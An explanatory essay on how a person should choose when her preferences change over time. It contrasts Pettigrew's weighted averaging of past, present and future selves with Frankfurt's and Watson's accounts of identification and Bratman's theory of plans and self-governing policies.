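# Self-governance through plans as an alternative to voting among selves

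## What problem are voting among selves and following plans meant to solve?

People want different things at different times, and a single choice often has to serve several of those times. Standard decision theory tells a person to pick the option that best serves what she values, given what she believes. But if her values change, this leaves open whether she should use the values she has when she decides, those she will have when the results arrive, or some mixture. One answer, aggregation among selves, treats a person's past, present and future selves as members of a group and combines their preferences into one ranking, by a vote or a weighted average. Another answer, self-governance through plans, grew out of work by the American philosophers Harry Frankfurt and Michael Bratman. It bases the choice instead on what the person has settled on and endorses.

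Anyone who acts for a person over months or years, such as a trustee, a carer or now the designer of an AI system, must also decide which of that person's changing preferences to follow. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that preferences change with development, context and experience, so a system fitted to them at one moment may misrepresent the person's longer-term commitments. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) asks which preference an AI should follow when someone's moral judgments shift, and makes the answer depend on why they shifted. A later judgment should count if it reflects well-formed preferences, but perhaps not if the person reached it without deliberating over all the information.

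### The student and the television

A student with a day job has resolved to study for a degree on weekday evenings. On Tuesday morning she still wants to. By evening she would rather watch television, and she does. On Wednesday morning she regrets it.

A preference ranks one option above another, and a utility is a number representing how much someone values an option. A time-slice is a person at one moment or over a short period, with the preferences she has then. Suppose the student's time-slices value the two ways of spending Tuesday evening as follows.

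| Time-slice | Study | Television |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday morning | 8 | 5 |
| Tuesday evening | 3 | 7 |
| Wednesday morning | 8 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 17 |

If each slice has one vote, study wins by 2 to 1. If we add up the utilities, study wins by 19 to 17. But if we divide the evening into four one-hour slices, each with the same evening preferences, television wins the vote by 4 to 2 and the sum by 38 to 28, even though nothing about the student has changed. Averaging the utilities doesn't change the winner, since it divides both totals by six.

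So the verdict depends on how many slices the evening contains, and there is no agreed way to count them. *Prudence and Perdurance* defines person-slices as instantaneous parts of a person and describes them as too brief to deliberate or act. Richard Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, allows that a self might last for years, from one change of preferences to the next. Moreno (2025), in *The (im)possibility of prudence*, grants that if time is dense, a life may have infinitely many stages and no unique division into stages. She assumes stages of equal length for her argument.

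Dividing the student's week wherever her preferences change would restore the three slices in the table. But as Moreno notes, stages divided by changes of attitude need not be equally long, so a four-hour evening could get the same vote as a decade of steady ambition. The result also depends on which changes count. If any new attitude starts a new slice, then an evening on which the student gets hungry, tires of one program and becomes absorbed in another is again split into several voters, all favoring television.

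The aggregator can reply by weighting each slice by its duration. Splitting then makes no difference, because four one-hour slices together carry the same weight as one four-hour slice. But the result still depends on how much time each slice is taken to cover. Suppose each morning slice covers only the hour before work, when the student is thinking about her degree, and the evening lasts four hours. Weighting by the hour gives study 28 and television 38, the same totals that splitting produced. If each morning slice instead covers a twelve-hour day, throughout which she would say, if asked, that she prefers to study, then study wins by 204 to 148. To weight by duration, someone therefore has to decide whether a preference counts while the person is busy with something else or asleep.

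With these utilities, television ranks above study if the evening's preferences get more than three-sevenths of the total weight. Anyone who sets the weight above or below that threshold should give the student a reason. Duration could be one, but it isn't obvious that a wish should count for more because it lasts until eleven o'clock.

### Pettigrew's weighted average

Pettigrew (2018) gives the most developed version of aggregation in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, which he worked out after years of trying to decide whether to adopt a child. He considers voting and rejects it. The economist Kenneth Arrow had proved that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can satisfy three conditions together: the group prefers one option to another whenever every member does; no member's ranking automatically becomes the group's; and the group's ranking of any two options depends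 only on how the members rank those two. Pettigrew thinks a person could do without the last condition. Dropping it usually raises the worry of tactical voting, but this mostly doesn't apply when the voters are one's own selves and the rankings are their true ones. His more important objection is that rankings leave out how strong each preference is, so a self who barely prefers study and a self who longs for it cast the same vote.

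He therefore combines utilities. To evaluate an outcome *o*, the self who is now deciding computes

U(*o*) = w₁u₁(*o*) + w₂u₂(*o*) + … + wₙuₙ(*o*)

Here u₁ to uₙ are the utilities that the person's past, present and future selves assign to *o*, and w₁ to wₙ are the weights given to those selves, which are non-negative and sum to one. Pettigrew calls each self's utility local and the weighted average global. If an option could lead to several outcomes, the deciding self multiplies each outcome's global utility by its probability and adds the results.

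The probabilities come only from the present self. Beliefs aim at the truth, and a present self who has responded properly to her evidence has already used what her earlier selves knew. On Pettigrew's view, values are different because a self whose values the chooser ignored would have a complaint. The rule also requires a common scale, so that the evening self's 7 means as much as the morning self's 7. Pettigrew devotes a chapter to answering philosophers who deny that such comparisons make sense even within one life.

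The rule works best for decisions that will change the person making them. Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, gives numbers for two people deciding whether to adopt. Either would keep their earlier values by remaining child-free.

| Case | Self | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy Parent | Before deciding | 12 | 8 |
| Happy Parent | After adopting | 4 | 128 |
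| Unhappy Parent | Before deciding | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy Parent | After adopting | 8 | 12 |

If the present self gets three-quarters of the weight and the future self one-quarter, adopting scores ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38 for Happy Parent, against 12 for remaining child-free. The rule gives this person a reason to adopt despite a mild present preference against it, which seems right given how much the later self would value the life that followed. For Unhappy Parent, adopting scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, against 120 for remaining child-free.

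Unhappy Parent is the more instructive case, because every self in it prefers parenthood and would vote to adopt. Yet adopting would lead to a life that the later self rates at 12, when a life rated at 120 was available with only slight regret. A ballot records only which life each self prefers, so it misses that the later self thinks poorly of both, whereas the weighted average takes this into account. In each case, the average also gives the same advice under almost any weighting that gives the future self meaningful weight. It favors adopting in Happy Parent if the future self has more than one-thirtieth of the weight, and remaining child-free in Unhappy Parent if the future self has more than about 7 percent.

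The student has no such margin, so her decision depends entirely on the weights she chooses. Pettigrew offers considerations to guide that choice, most of them closer to morality than to rationality. A person should normally give every self some weight, though none to a self whose values she finds abhorrent. She may owe more to a past self who made sacrifices for her, or to a future self whom the decision affects disproportionately. She may, but need not, favor selves with whom she shares more memories, beliefs and values. She may also weight all her selves equally, but he does not think reason requires this, since it can alienate her from her own decisions by binding her to the wishes of remote selves in whom she does not recognize herself. Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a short public version of the theory, acknowledges that all this "leaves a lot of wiggle room."

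It leaves the student too much to work out. Her Tuesday morning and Tuesday evening selves share nearly all their memories and beliefs, so closeness in those respects hardly distinguishes them. The decision affects the evening self most, because she has to sit with the textbook, and that is a reason to give her more weight. But if she does study, Wednesday's self benefits from the sacrifice.

Burri (2022), in a *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves*, makes the general point with one of Pettigrew's own examples. Fernando can bind himself now to give a tenth of his pension to charity, knowing that once retired he will want to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks he should do so, partly because Fernando is closer to his present self than to the retired one. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who prefers the portraits now but will prefer charity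 later. By the same reasoning, Fernanda should bind herself to the portraits. One could answer that charity is the morally better preference and deserves more weight. Burri observes that the theory can easily accommodate this, but she sees that as a problem, because the strictly rational part of the theory requires only that the weights sum to one and so doesn't settle what Fernando or Fernanda should do.

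Another difficulty is that the weights may change over time. Pettigrew expects that people will often give the most weight to their present self. Suppose the student always gives half the weight to her current slice and a quarter to each of the others. With the same utilities throughout, study leads by 6.75 to 5.5 on Tuesday morning, but television leads by 6 to 5.5 on Tuesday evening. Pettigrew accepts such reversals. He argues that someone who chooses for a group must give weight to what the others value, but need not adopt the weights they would assign if they were choosing. That may be correct about what rationality permits, but it is less useful to a person who wants to know in the evening whether the morning's verdict still binds her.

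### What the person has settled on

The table of utilities shows that the student preferred to study on Tuesday morning, but it leaves out that she had resolved weeks earlier to study on weekday evenings. She had not given up that resolution when she reached for the remote control. The rival answer starts from what she has settled on and stands behind. From that standpoint, her evening preference is something to deal with, whereas an aggregator would count it as one more vote.

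A plan, in this sense, is an intention about future action. Unlike a preference, it settles what to do; a person can prefer Lisbon to Rome for years without intending to visit either. In his *Précis of Michael E. Bratman, Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, Bratman stresses that plans are partial and shape later thinking. A student who plans to study on Tuesday still has to decide which chapter to read and where to sit, and the plan gives her a reason to do so. It also rules out conflicting options, such as dinner with a friend at the same time.

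A policy is a general intention that covers a recurring kind of situation. "Study on weekday evenings" is a policy, and reading chapter four this Tuesday is a plan that applies it. From here on, "commitment" means any plan or policy that a person has adopted and not given up. It does not include promises to other people, because someone else can hold the promiser to them or release her.

Some of a person's thoughts and desires have a stronger claim to represent her than others. Frankfurt thinks this depends on whether she wants a given desire to be the one that moves her, while Bratman thinks it depends on her plans and policies, especially those about what to count as a reason. Bratman's *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* says that some attitudes "speak for" the agent, as quoted in Metapsychology's review of the book.

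If this is right, the problem of counting slices does not arise in its original form, because dividing the evening into four produces four slices that prefer television and still only one policy. But a resolution is also formed at a particular time, so the planning theorist has to explain why an intention the student formed in September should take priority over what she wants now.

### Brief shifts and lasting changes

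How pressing her question is depends on whether the evening's change is temporary or lasting. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew describes someone who at one o'clock wants to spend five minutes on social media, wants thirty once he has logged on, and returns to his original preference as soon as he logs off. This change is brief and tied to a particular situation, whereas becoming a parent, emigrating or learning of a serious illness can change what a person values for good. Pettigrew observes that most people side with the earlier preference in the social media case but are much less inclined to do so when the change is lasting.

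The student's evening looks like the social media case, because on Wednesday she wants to have studied. But if she stopped caring about the degree over the winter and no longer felt regret in the mornings, her utilities at eight in the evening could still be 3 and 7. Her preferences on a single evening therefore cannot show whether she is giving in to temptation or has changed her mind, so anyone advising her has to look at the days before and after.

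Some familiar remedies for temptation don't address whether the morning self should get her way, because they work equally well whether or not she should. The student could leave the remote control with a neighbor or go straight from work to the library, and the social media user could install an app that logs him off after five minutes.

On Pettigrew's own account of temptation, the student's case would not call for aggregating the values of different selves. *Choosing for Changing Selves* discusses Bill, a lifelong atheist who is terrified on his deathbed and wants a priest. Economists often model temptation as a temporary change of preference. Pettigrew objects that this leaves out the inner conflict, because if Bill's values had switched, his wishes and actions would agree and he would feel no tension. He holds that Bill still has his atheist values but that fear keeps him from acting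 on them. Brenda, by contrast, converts after days in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà*, while she believes she is years from death. When a car accident later puts her on her deathbed, her wish for a priest expresses values she really has.

If the student is like Bill, the evening figures of 3 and 7 measure the pull of the sofa, not her utilities. Her evening self still gives study a value of 8 and television a value of 5. All three slices then agree and study wins by 24 to 15. It would still win however finely we sliced the evening. But to enter those figures, the aggregator must first separate what the student values at eight o'clock from what merely moves her, and adding up utilities gives no method for doing that.

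## What makes a desire a person's own?

The student who watches television on Tuesday evening is, in an ordinary sense, doing what she wants. If her wish to study still represents her better, something other than its strength must explain why. Frankfurt proposed that the explanation lies in her attitude to her own desires, and he kept revising the proposal for decades. He was trying to explain identification, the relation that makes a desire the person's own and not merely something that occurs in her. Bratman (2009) reports in *Identification, Decision, and Treating as a Reason* that Frankfurt came to think identification fundamental to any philosophy of mind and action.

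### Three addicts

Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, starts with first-order desires, which are desires to do or not do something. A person can have many of these, can be unaware of some and may never act on most. Frankfurt calls the desire that moves her, or would move her if she acted, her will. Her will can differ from her intention. The student may firmly intend to study but go to the sofa instead because her desire to do so is stronger.

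People also have second-order desires, which are desires to have or not to have certain desires. Some of these have little to do with how a person wants to act. Frankfurt imagines a physician who treats drug addicts and wants to feel a craving for the drug in order to understand them better. The physician doesn't want to take the drug, and might even arrange to make taking it impossible if the craving came. A second-order volition is a second-order desire for a particular desire to be the one that moves a person to act. In Frankfurt's example, which is close to the student's case, a man wants the desire to concentrate on his work to be what motivates him. It follows that he already has that desire, and the only question is whether it or some other desire will move him.

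Frankfurt calls a creature that has desires but no second-order volitions a wanton. On his view, all non-human animals and very young children are wantons, and adults act wantonly some of the time. A wanton may reason well about how to get what it wants, but it doesn't care which of its desires it acts on. Frankfurt denies that wantons are persons. *Frankfurt II*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, describes this as a bit stipulative for adults. Frankfurt admits that the usage is somewhat arbitrary, and his account of identification doesn't depend on it.

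He illustrates the theory with three drug addicts who have the same physiological condition and who all give in whenever the craving comes. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to resist it. The willing addict is delighted with his, and if the craving began to fade he would take steps to renew it. The wanton addict has no view on the matter. Frankfurt gives no numbers, but suppose that each addict wants the drug with strength 9 and wants to refrain with strength 4. (The willing addict, let us say, dislikes needles.)

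| Addict | Desire to take the drug | Desire to refrain | Desire he wants to act on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwilling | 9 | 4 | Refraining |
| Willing | 9 | 4 | Taking the drug |
| Wanton | 9 | 4 | No preference |

In every case, counting these first-order desires gives one for the drug and one against it, and weighing them gives 9 against 4. So neither method distinguishes the unwilling addict from the willing one. We also can't say that the unwilling addict doesn't want the drug, because then, as Rostbøll (2004) points out in *Freedom as Satisfaction?*, he would not be an addict.

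On Frankfurt's account, the unwilling addict takes sides by forming a second-order volition. He makes one desire "more truly his own" and withdraws from the other, which is why he can meaningfully say that the force moving him to take the drug is not his own. Treating the last column as another weight to add would miss this. Suppose he wants, with strength 6, to act on his desire to refrain. Refraining then scores 10 and the drug 9, which seems right. But if his hatred of the addiction drops from 6 to 3 on a bad night, refraining scores only 7, and the craving would count as what he really wants even though he is still struggling against it.

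The willing addict and the unwilling addict both take the drug tonight, but only the unwilling addict would take a cure. If the student wants to act on her desire to study, she is like the unwilling addict in this respect, no matter how long the evening lasts.

### The regress, and Watson's alternative

A second-order volition is itself a desire, so why should it have authority over other desires? If its authority comes from a third-order desire that endorses it, we can ask the same question about that desire, and so on without end. If it needs no endorsement, it is unclear why a first-order desire should need one. Gary Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, makes the point by asking whether someone could be a wanton about her own second-order volitions, having several and not caring which prevailed. Those volitions would then only add to the number of competing desires. Chen (2024), in *Frankfurt's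 concept of identification*, describes three ways out, all unattractive for Frankfurt: he can accept the infinite regress, cut it off arbitrarily, or admit that the hierarchy is incomplete and that something else supplies the authority.

Frankfurt anticipated this problem in 1971. He wrote that when a person identifies "decisively" with a desire, this commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders of desire, leaving no further question about them to ask. Watson thought this was either arbitrary or an admission that the higher orders do not explain what makes a desire a person's own. If decisive commitment is what matters, a person could commit herself directly to a course of action without forming a higher-order desire.

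Watson's account separates valuing from desiring. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. Yet he gives the injury no value, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh. Watson suggests that a person's values are the principles and ends she would say define a good, fulfilling and defensible life, if she were calm and not deceiving herself. Together they make up her standpoint, the attitudes that determine where she stands on a practical question. She acts freely when her values determine what she does, but not when some other source of motivation takes over.

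This gives the regress a natural place to stop. A person can reject one of her values only on the basis of others that she keeps. She cannot reject them all at once, because she would have no values left on which to base the rejection. Watson also reverses Frankfurt's order of explanation. The student first asks what is worth doing with the evening, rather than which of her desires she prefers. She concludes that studying is worth doing, and the same reasons lead her to want the desire to study to prevail. Pettigrew relies on much the same distinction in the case of Bill, the frightened atheist.

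The valuing view struggles to explain why people happily do things they see little value in. Suppose a woman stays up past midnight with a thriller she considers worthless, knows she would do better to sleep, and is entirely content to keep reading. On Watson's 1975 account she is acting against her standpoint, yet her desire to find out who did it is not alien to her. The *Frankfurt II* notes record that Watson later conceded the point about acting for fun. Frankfurt's account handles the case better because identification, as he understands it, does not require approval. In *Identification*, Holton (2009) describes it as acceptance and notes that a person can identify with a desire they regard as trivial.

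Watson also recognizes that a desire can color a person's judgment while it lasts. At eight o'clock the student may sincerely judge that an evening off is the best use of her time, though she thought otherwise at noon and will think otherwise again the next day. The reference to a cool moment is meant to exclude such judgments. But it also makes a person's values depend on which moment we consider, and Watson acknowledges that cases like the student's make it hard to say what a person's values are.

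### From decision to satisfaction

Frankfurt kept the hierarchy of desires and tried to explain why a person may stop evaluating them at ever higher levels. In "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987), he admitted that his earlier talk of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure", and compared identification to checking a sum. Someone who adds a column of figures could keep checking the result indefinitely, but she has a reason to stop, beyond impatience, once her results agree and she expects further checks to agree too. Frankfurt argued that a person can likewise stop evaluating her desires without being arbitrary once no disturbing conflict remains.

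Many people do find a conflict between their desires. In the 1987 paper, Frankfurt argues that by deciding in favor of one desire, a person makes it fully her own and turns its rival into what he calls an outlaw. He gives the example of a man who wants to congratulate an acquaintance on a success but also feels a jealous urge to hurt him. If the man sides decisively with the wish to congratulate, the jealousy may remain, but it now conflicts with the man himself rather than with his other desire, as Peeters (2016) explains in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*.

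This improves on Frankfurt's 1971 account. A decision is something the person does, so it is not just another desire that needs endorsement. Wholeheartedness, meaning the absence of unresolved conflict in the will, gives her a reason to stop asking further questions. Chen objects that the decision may still be arbitrary, because Frankfurt allows people to identify with a desire for no reason at all. Chen describes someone who decides without any reservation but can say only "I just feel like it." The absence of conflict gives this person a reason to stop questioning the desire, but not a good reason for having it. Frankfurt can accept this, because a foolish desire may still be hers. He also doesn't suppose that people usually choose their commitments without any basis. In his Tanner Lectures, Frankfurt (2005) describes reason and love as sources of both decisive motivation and rigorous constraint.

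Holton raises two deeper objections. First, Frankfurt never explains what a decision is in terms of desires, so he seems to have added a new kind of attitude to the theory without analyzing it. Holton remarks that the result looks more like Bratman's view. Second, decisions don't guarantee a consistent will. Suppose the student decides for study over television, television over exercise, and exercise over study. She might try to break the cycle by permanently ruling out the loser of each comparison. If she compares study with television first, she ends up exercising. If she starts with television and exercise, she ends up studying, and if she starts with exercise and study, she ends up watching television. Even though her decisions are firm, the outcome depends on the order in which she happened to make them, which is a familiar defect of majority voting.

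Another, more everyday problem is that a person can decide to put an old resentment behind her and find the next morning that she is as divided as before. By the time of "The Faintest Passion" (1992), Frankfurt accepted that nobody can end ambivalence simply by an act of will. He instead explained identification through satisfaction. On this account, a person identifies with a desire when she has a higher-order desire in its favor and is satisfied with that higher-order desire. Satisfaction is a state of the whole psychic system that consists in "the absence of any tendency or inclination to alter its condition." She need not think her condition is the best possible, and she might find a change acceptable, but she has no active interest in bringing one about.

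Defining satisfaction as an absence ends the regress. If being satisfied required a further belief or an attitude of approval, we could ask whether the person was satisfied with that too, but an absence needs no endorsement. The account also fits people who are wholehearted without effort, such as those Frankfurt described in 1971, who want to be kind and are moved by kindness without forethought or self-control. But on this account, a person no longer does anything to make a desire her own. Frankfurt had described people estranged from their own will as passive bystanders, and Peeters objects that the account makes everyone something like a bystander. *The Passivity of Self-Satisfaction* offers a partial defense, arguing that Frankfurt wanted to avoid passivity in how people care about what they care about, and that critics looking for normative foundations have often missed this.

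### Ambivalence, resignation and disowned desires

Suppose the student wants her ambition to govern her evenings, but also wants to be someone who rests when she is tired. Her conflict is now between second-order desires. In 1971 Frankfurt held that someone in this position is in danger of having no second-order volition at all, and that a severe enough conflict "destroys him as a person." He later distinguished conflicts that a person can settle by scheduling, as when she wants both to see a film and to play football, from those in which she has opposing attitudes towards the same thing. Freud's patient the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father, had the second kind of conflict and could not settle it by scheduling a time for each feeling.

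Frankfurt would have such a patient become wholehearted, but the philosopher David Velleman thought this would make him worse. On Velleman's reading, the Rat Man was ill because he acknowledged only his love and cut himself off from his hatred, so the two emotions did not mix. Frankfurt replied that repression hides a desire from consciousness, whereas identification does not. That seems right, since the unwilling addict is well aware of his craving, but it does not follow that everyone is better off undivided. Feldman and Hazlett argue in *In Defense of Ambivalence* that ambivalence sometimes contributes to a person's wellbeing. An emigrant, for instance, may be glad she left and still wish she had stayed, and her life might be poorer if she stopped feeling either.

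The best reply on Frankfurt's behalf is to give up wholeheartedness as a universal ideal and keep it as a condition for having a settled standpoint. If the emigrant is divided about whether to go home, she does not yet stand for either choice, and a friend who insisted that she did would be misdescribing her. Chen prefers to weaken identification itself, so that a person identifies weakly with a desire when she forms a second-order volition endorsing it, even if she remains in conflict, and strongly only when she does so wholeheartedly. The advantage is that divided people can own some of their desires. But the student may then identify weakly with both her ambition and her wish to rest. If we choose between them by the degree of identification, we are again weighing desires, this time second-order ones.

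The satisfaction account has a different problem with people who have no inclination to change because they lack the energy. If the student became depressed, she might watch television every night, accept that this is how she spends her evenings, and feel no pull towards anything else. Velleman cites depression as a case where someone is satisfied in Frankfurt's sense because a pathological force has sapped her will. Peeters adds that her indifference looks much like a wanton's.

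Frankfurt anticipated part of this. He says the absence of any tendency to change must be reflective, "neither deliberately contrived nor wantonly unselfconscious," and must result from the person's understanding and evaluation of her own condition. The depressed student doesn't qualify, because she leaves things as they are out of exhaustion. Someone who is merely resigned may understand her condition very well, so we also need to ask whether she would take a better alternative if one became available and required little sacrifice. A clerk who has stopped hoping to leave a job he hates, but would resign tomorrow if another firm offered him work, still has an inclination to change that hopelessness has suppressed.

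These replies save the theory from the obvious counterexamples, but they bring evaluation back into it. If the student's evaluation of her condition is a further attitude, we can ask what gives that attitude its authority. If it needs no further authority because it expresses what she values, Frankfurt has moved much closer to Watson's view. Asking about alternatives may also give the wrong answer in deep depression, because the person might reject everything on offer. We would then have to ask what she thought before she fell ill, or what she would think after recovering, and her present satisfaction doesn't determine how much weight either answer should have.

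A third group of hard cases concerns people who act on desires they disown. Peeters asks whose desire the jealous man's urge is, if not his. Frankfurt answers that it belongs to him in the way a spasm of his arm does. The urge occurs in his history and nobody else's, which Frankfurt calls a "gross literal truth", but this doesn't show that the urge represents him.

Scanlon (2002), in *Reasons and Passions*, thinks the disagreement arises from confusing whether an attitude can count for or against a person when others assess him with whether it is fully his own, in the sense that it helps make him who he is. He describes a husband who sincerely thinks his wife's feelings matter but never thinks of them while making plans. The husband knows this about himself and makes a point of stopping to consider her. His wife might appreciate the effort and still reasonably regret that he needs to make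 it. She learns something about him from his inattention, even though he rejects it and corrects for it.

Scanlon's distinction helps with the student too. On Frankfurt's account, if she watches television while wanting her desire to study to prevail, she acts on a desire she has disowned. Yet she seems less helpless than the unwilling addict, since she would probably have switched the television off if a friend had telephoned. Watson admits that his own distinction between valuing and desiring does not separate ordinary weakness from compulsion, and Frankfurt's hierarchy doesn't either. But a theory of identification need not settle whether she could have resisted. We can say that she identifies with her desire to study and leave open how much we should blame her for not studying.

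A person may disown a desire every evening and still act on it every evening. Velleman suspects that people who identify with only some of their motives are mistaking a flattering picture of themselves for the truth, and some of them surely are. Frankfurt can allow for this, because he accepts that people deceive themselves about their second-order desires as readily as about their first-order ones. Conduct is also evidence of sincerity. The unwilling addict fights his craving and would welcome a cure. If someone says he hates gambling but turns down every chance to make it harder for himself to gamble, we have reason to doubt him.

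### Endorsement at a moment

So far the student has disowned her evening desire to watch television while acting on it. Suppose instead that by eight o'clock she wants to act on that desire and has no reservations, just as she had none about studying that morning. On the 1992 account she is satisfied both times, so she identifies with the desire to study in the morning and with the desire to watch television in the evening. She has no conflict at either time, and the definition does not cover the conflict between her morning and evening standpoints.

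Frankfurt comes closest to this problem when he compares making a decision to checking a sum. Someone who stops checking can expect that accurate reviews will "endlessly" confirm her result. Similarly, a student who wholeheartedly decides to study would expect to agree with that decision later. But if she thinks differently on Tuesday evening, this shows only that her expectation was wrong, not whether she was mistaken in the morning or is mistaken now. Holton doubts that identifying with a desire requires such confidence, since people can settle a question while suspecting that they will reopen it.

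Watson's appeal to cool moments would favor the student's morning endorsement, if she is calmer then. But a person can also change her mind calmly and for good. In *Freedom of the Heart*, Helm argues that philosophical accounts of freedom typically fail to capture the freedom to change what one cares about, which he considers central to being a person. An account that always favored the earlier endorsement would deny the student that freedom. If the latest endorsement always won, she could lose the degree to any evening change of heart that was wholehearted enough. Counting her endorsements across the week would again require us to decide how many time-slices the evening contains. In *Structures of Agency*, Bratman looks for the authority to settle such conflicts in policies about one's own deliberation, which a person can maintain from one day to the next.

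## How do plans and policies come to speak for a person?

Bratman worked out a theory of intention before he applied it to identification. *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (Bratman 1987) treats intentions as parts of larger plans that organize a person's activities over time and coordinate them with other people's. Philosophers had often tried to reduce an intention to some combination of desire and belief. On that view, a student's intention to study on Tuesday consists of her desire to pass her exams and her belief that studying will help. Bratman starts instead from the way her intention settles what to do, which he explains by describing how the intention changes her later thinking.

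### What plans do

The student could leave the decision until Tuesday evening. Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), gives two reasons why people plan ahead instead. Deliberation takes time and other resources, which may be short when it is time to act. People also need to fit their own activities together and coordinate them with other people's. If the student waits until seven o'clock to choose, the library may have closed and her study partner may have gone out.

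Her plans form a hierarchy. The plan to get a degree is at the top, the policy of studying on weekday evenings is below it, and the plan to read chapter four this Tuesday is below that. She can change a lower plan and keep the ones above it. Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, gives the example of a law student who switches from criminal law to tort law while continuing the same degree.

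Her plans are also partial. They may leave some hours open, or specify an end and leave the means for later. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) point out in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* that detailed plans for the distant future are often of little use, because the world may change in ways nobody can anticipate. The student doesn't need to decide in September where she will sit on a Tuesday in March.

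When that Tuesday comes, she has to decide how to carry out her plan to study, and the plan limits her options. Suppose that in the morning she gives an evening of study at the library a rating of 8, an evening of study at the kitchen table a 7, and dinner with a friend a 9. If she compared all three afresh, she would choose dinner. But she can't have dinner and study at the same time, so her plan rules out dinner before she compares her options, and she chooses the library over the kitchen table. She then has to work out further details, such as how to get there from work by seven. At seven, she will normally start reading without reconsidering her decision.

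Bratman calls this exclusion of incompatible options a filter of admissibility. He says that plans provide "framework reasons," which help determine which options a person should be weighing at all. If the student treated her plan as one more desire to study, it would only add something to the library's 8, and a sufficiently good dinner could still outweigh it. Bratman holds that framework reasons have force because planning, overall, helps satisfy her rational desires.

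### The norms of planning

Plans can play these roles only if they fit together and last. *Précis of Michael E. Bratman, Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* names four norms, which the student could violate as follows.

| Norm | What it requires | How the student could violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | It must be possible to carry out a plan, given what the person believes | She intends to study at the library on Tuesday evening but believes it will be closed |
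| Agglomeration | It must be possible to carry out all her intentions together | She intends to study at seven and also intends to work a colleague's shift at seven |
| Means-end coherence | She must settle on the necessary means in time | She intends to take the June exam, knows that registration closes on Friday, and neither registers nor gives up the exam |
| Stability | She must not keep reopening what she has settled | She asks herself every evening whether to continue with the degree |

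Desires don't have to meet these standards. The student can want to be at the library and at dinner at the same hour without being irrational, but if she intends both, at least one of her arrangements will fail.

Agglomeration needs some exceptions. Someone with forty appointments next month may expect at least one to fall through, even though she has no reason to doubt any particular one. Her intentions then don't fit perfectly with her beliefs, but it would be silly to cancel anything. Bratman's *Rational Planning Agency* (2017) allows exceptions to the norms for cases like this, as well as for trivial and tragic ones.

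### When to reopen a plan

Stability is a matter of degree. If the student learns that the library has flooded, she has to reconsider, because she can't rationally intend to do what she believes impossible. If she learns that the exam will cover chapter four, she has another reason to go ahead. The cases in between are harder. In Bratman's example, someone who has decided to go to the theater instead of a piano concert finds that the tickets cost more than he expected, or hears that a string quartet is also playing that night. He can still carry out his plan, but he now has some reason to reconsider it.

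The philosopher Donald Davidson compared an intention to an "interim report" on what seems best given present beliefs. A report loses its standing once the beliefs behind it change, which might suggest that a person should always reconsider a plan when that happens. Bratman objects that reconsidering takes time and that people adjust their other plans to the ones they have already made. If a student gives up Tuesday's study session, she may also have to move Wednesday's and let down her study partner. A change of plan that looks slightly better may therefore not be worth the trouble of working it out.

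The student can't work out in every case whether to reconsider, since that would take time too. People mostly rely on habits that determine what they notice and what makes them stop and think. Suppose that new information bears on her plan on 100 evenings in a year. On 90 of them, reconsidering would leave her 1 unit worse off. On the other 10, it would lead her to change her plan and leave her 5 units better off overall. Compared with never reconsidering, always reconsidering would leave her 40 units worse off over the year. But a habit that makes her reconsider on 8 of the 10 evenings when it helps, and on only 5 of the other 90, would leave her 35 units better off.

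Bratman judges such habits by their long-term effects, including whether other people can rely on her, and judges what she does each evening by whether it follows a reasonable habit. On the two evenings when the habit misses a good opportunity, it is still reasonable for her to carry on studying, even though she would have changed her plan if she had thought about it. Bratman, Israel and Pollack faced the same trade-off when they designed an artificial planning agent. Their design filters out options that conflict with existing plans, but includes an override for important problems and opportunities. If the override is too sensitive, the plans no longer spare the agent any deliberation, and if it is not sensitive enough, the agent misses major changes in its circumstances.

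This account resembles rule utilitarianism, which assesses rules by their consequences and acts by the rules. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart objected that it is superstitious "rule-worship" to follow a useful rule when breaking it would clearly do more good. To avoid a similar charge, Bratman limits the authority of the habits. The student should reconsider if it is obvious to her that she would do better to, and she has no special reason to distrust her judgment.

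So far, only the person's beliefs have changed. Bratman's 1992 account mostly assumes that her basic desires stay the same, but on Tuesday evening the student learns nothing new and simply prefers television. The account so far doesn't show that her plan speaks for her when she prefers to do something else. An efficient burglar's plans also give him problems to solve and rule out some options, yet he might wish he were not a burglar.

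### Policies about what counts as a reason

Bratman explains when an attitude speaks for a person by appealing to what he calls self-governing policies, which are policies about how much weight to give a desire or other consideration when deliberating. For example, "Study on weekday evenings" is a policy about what to do, while "When deciding how to spend a weekday evening, don't count wanting to watch television as a reason" is a self-governing policy. *Segmented Agency* (Millgram 2013) illustrates the idea with a hiring committee, which might decide to give an applicant's field great weight, use affirmative action only to break ties, and ignore the applicant's rank.

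If the student follows her policy when she deliberates on Tuesday evening, her desire to watch television, which has a strength of 7, doesn't enter the comparison. A strength of 70 wouldn't change her conclusion, although it would make her more likely to act against it. She can be tired of her policy on a bad night and still have it, because she has it until she gives it up.

In *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000), Bratman begins his argument for the authority of such policies with three features of adult human beings: they reflect on their motives, they make plans and policies, and they see themselves as agents who persist over time and carry projects through. The third feature leads him to the theory of personal identity that descends from John Locke. Locke held, roughly, that someone is the same person as an earlier one if she remembers that person's experiences.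 Later philosophers in this tradition also count other psychological ties, including the tie between an intention and the action that carries it out.

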